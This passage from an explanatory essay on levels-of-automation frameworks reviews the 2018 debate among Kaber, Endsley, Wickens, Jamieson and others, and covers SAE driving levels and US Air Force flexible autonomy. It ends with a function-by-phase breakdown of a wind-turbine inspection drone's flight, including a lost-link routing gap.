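| Holding position near a blade | UAV | The operator can see a storm approaching | A display of how close the UAV is to its wind limit, and a "back away" command |
| Finding a crack | Operator | The UAV can mark dark lines in the picture | Marks that the operator can inspect and dismiss |
| Choosing a new route | UAV, with the operator's approval | The operator may know that a crane is about to move | A picture of the obstacle, and a way to edit the route |

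The route change is at level 5 whether or not the operator can see the obstacle and edit the route. An operator who sees only "Approve new route?" can do little except agree, so the approval adds almost no safety. The coactive analysis therefore produces concrete requirements that the level does not.

However, Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, notes that coactive design requires a planned workflow and data on what each party can do. A team that has not yet chosen its sensors or decided how many operators to employ has neither.

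### The 2018 debate

David Kaber, who drew up a ten-level list with Mica Endsley in 1999, reviewed the criticisms of levels in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, and other researchers replied in the same issue. Much of the argument was about whether levels can predict how well people will work with a machine.

EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports three of the criticisms of levels that Kaber acknowledged: designers should not use some of the levels, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they address the wrong design question. He also accepted that experiments on levels had given conflicting results.

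He still wanted to keep levels because they are handy and designers have nothing better. He proposed that researchers describe each level in more detail, including its likely effects on the operator's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He used the SAE levels for cars as his example, and argued that Level 3 should involve the person more in navigation and monitoring.

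The other defenders wanted to keep levels as part of something larger:

- **Christopher Wickens** defended his degree-of-automation model. In Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, he argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber's summary, he conceded that people's responses sometimes change abruptly from one level to the next, which the existing models do not explain.
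- **Mica Endsley** also found levels useful but too narrow. Her own model of how people oversee autonomous systems includes the level as one design choice among several. The slides of Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, also set out an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is happening and be able to take over. Choosing a better level cannot fully solve this.
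- **Christopher Miller** accepted that dividing automation into levels can isolate some causes and effects. But he argued that the division loses details that designers need. He wanted designers to concentrate on how people and machines share an understanding of the work and negotiate who does what.

Thomas Sheridan, whose scale started much of this work, defended levels less than might be expected. He wrote that making a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and that designers would continue to rely mostly on experience, art and trial and error. But he still seems to have thought that levels were worth repairing as descriptions. *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) argues that the definition of Level 3 is incomplete and that at least one important level is missing, and suggests two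 ways to fix the problem.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went furthest and suggested that researchers consider dropping levels. Only four of the 18 experiments in the best-known meta-analysis used participants who were not students, and in one of those four, military participants did tasks outside their expertise. They found little sign of a consistent effect in the four. They conceded that levels may give useful predictions for simple work. They found no systematic flaw in the researchers' methods and suspected that the concept itself was at fault.

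Four studies are too few to show that there is no effect in complex work. The meta-analysis also recorded an effect of zero where a study found no significant difference, and small studies often find none. The results therefore give more reason to doubt the predictions than to accept a rival theory.

Jamieson and Skraaning's examples of practical use in industry include a working group's 2013 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration. The group found that several airlines had written policies that gave pilots a simple hierarchy of automation levels. After using these policies, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. They changed the policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination.

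The second example comes from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from Schlumberger said that a technical group had been reviewing levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. This is one anecdote, but the people present were designing automated machinery and had reason to want a useful tool.

Kaber cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the SAE scale is an agreement among interested parties, with some awkward omissions. Its levels do not count automatic emergency braking, so a car that brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian can still be Level 0.

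The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of levels. A scale can accurately describe who approves a route even if it fails to predict how operators will perform. According to Kaber's summary, Mary Cummings saw no use for levels in design but accepted that they can classify systems.

### Why levels survive

Many users of levels want to classify systems. A legislator has to decide which cars need a licensed driver, and a buyer may have to narrow many products to a shortlist. An article in Technology and Society explains that people need ways to describe, compare and categorise new technologies and to keep their risks in mind. It also argues that a scheme makes a poor roadmap if it points in one direction without regard to whether the destination is desirable.

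Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* that the driving levels were meant to give engineers some clarity but now benefit developers far more than the public. A company that advertises "Level 4" gets credit for being near the top of the scale, even if its vehicle works on only one street.

Levels also take little effort to use early in a project. Kaber suggests starting with the 1999 list to find workable divisions of labour, then moving to more demanding methods such as coactive design once the team has a detailed design or a prototype. This seems sensible, provided the team does not keep the first sketch as its specification.

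Labels are less useful to testers. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) distinguish simple automation, such as anti-lock brakes that respond to a threshold, from systems that build a model of the world and devise their own actions, in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, written for the US defence department's testers. A machine with ten inputs that can each take ten values has ten billion possible combinations, too many to test. Testers therefore need to see how the machine makes its decisions to find out whether it misperceived the situation, reasoned badly or chose a poor action.

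Sparrow and colleagues give the example of two Teslas that hit stationary fire engines at 60 miles an hour while in "autopilot" mode. The system was at SAE Level 2, so the driver was supposed to be watching. The level does not help an investigator find out whether the software failed to detect the fire engines or detected them and did nothing. A level can help testers decide which rules apply, but they need other information to find out whether the vehicle is safe.

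### Flexible autonomy and defence guidance

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), an advisory paper that Endsley issued as the service's chief scientist, keeps levels but applies them differently. Under its "flexible autonomy", control of a function, a subsystem or a whole vehicle can pass back and forth between a person and the software as conditions change. Each function has its own level, which can change during the mission. The six levels are:

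- fully manual;
- implementation aiding, in which the system carries out what the person decides;
- situation awareness support, in which it combines data for the person;
- decision aiding, in which it lists and ranks options;
- supervisory control, in which it does everything but the person can intervene;
- full autonomy, in which the person cannot intervene.

The paper's example of full autonomy is a system on the F-16 fighter that prevents collisions with the ground. It continuously predicts possible escape paths, takes control at the last possible moment, pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. The pilot flies the rest of the mission, so the aircraft reaches the top level for only a few seconds and in one function. A single level for the whole aircraft would leave out either this system or the pilot's role.

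In most cases the person decides when to use a higher level. The paper lists five considerations for this decision: whether people can trust the software in the situation, whether they can check its performance, how much harm a mistake could do, how much they need its speed or reach, and how easy it is to work with. The software should take over by itself only in special cases, such as when the pilot is unconscious, the link is down or there is no time to ask.

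Flexible autonomy meets the Defense Science Board's objection that functions and levels change during a mission. It only partly meets the objection of Bradshaw and colleagues, who argue that people and machines often work on a task together, so that there is nothing to hand over. Handovers also create risks. In the paper's example, a pilot wants to abandon a landing while the software is still trying to land. The paper therefore recommends that the person and the software share their goals, predictions and interpretation of the data. It also advises designers to automate only where necessary, and at the lowest level necessary. This rule is useful for functions that generate options or make decisions, which people find harder to supervise, but it still depends on ranking the levels.

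US rules for weapons, including the Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system, use functions and conditions instead of a general scale. In 2015 the US Air Force described the department's directive as barring a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from selecting new targets by itself if it loses its communications link. The rule specifies a function, a condition and a limit that engineers can test. IMO's code for ships similarly uses a grid of functions and voyage phases.

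### One inspection flight, function by function

The same approach works for the inspection UAV. Suppose its 25-minute flight consists of five minutes flying to the turbine, 15 minutes taking photographs, and five minutes returning and landing.

| Function | Planning | Flight out | Photography | Return and landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying level | – | UAV | UAV | UAV |
| Avoiding obstacles | Operator marks known hazards | UAV | UAV | UAV; operator checks the landing area |
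| Choosing the route | Operator | UAV follows the plan | UAV proposes, operator approves | UAV follows the plan |
| Choosing photographs | Operator lists the blades | – | Operator | – |
| Judging damage | – | – | Operator, on live video | Engineers, after landing |
| Managing the battery | Operator sets a limit | UAV | UAV warns; operator may cut the work short | UAV |

The operator was busy for 60% of the flight, which put the UAV at levels 4 to 6 for human independence under ALFUS. The table shows that the operator had almost nothing to do for ten minutes and was busy for all of the other 15. A company could have one operator run two UAVs by scheduling the second one's photography after the first one's, but the 60% average would suggest that one person could never handle two.

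The table also helps designers find a dangerous gap. Suppose the radio link drops while the UAV is behind the tower. The UAV tries to fly home, but the tower blocks the direct route. The UAV can steer around a nearby obstacle by itself, but it needs the operator's approval for a new route and cannot request it without the link. It might hover until the battery runs low and then try the same blocked route again. Grading its route changes at level 5 is correct while the link works but does not reveal this problem.

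The operator could approve a way out before the UAV goes behind the tower, or the UAV could be allowed to choose its own way home whenever the link is down. The second option would give the UAV more authority after it loses its link, whereas the directive on weapons prevents a semi-autonomous weapon from gaining any. Both rules are reasonable because flying home and selecting a target carry very different risks, so a single rule for "loss of link" would suit one of them badly.

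This way of describing a vehicle takes much more work. Six functions and four phases give 24 entries. Splitting the three flight phases by whether there is a link raises the total to 42, and splitting them again by calm or gusty weather raises it to 78. Someone has to check each entry that matters and update it whenever the software changes, because without tests a detailed table can be as wrong as a single number.

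Comparing vehicles is also harder. Two manufacturers might divide the flight into different phases and functions, so a buyer could compare their tables only by specifying the headings itself. Even then, one UAV might need less help with its route while another managed its battery better, and the tables would not show which to buy. Operators could not memorise 78 entries before a flight either. They would need a summary that is longer than "level 5" but that they can act on, such as "steers round obstacles, asks before changing its route, and comes home by itself if the link drops".
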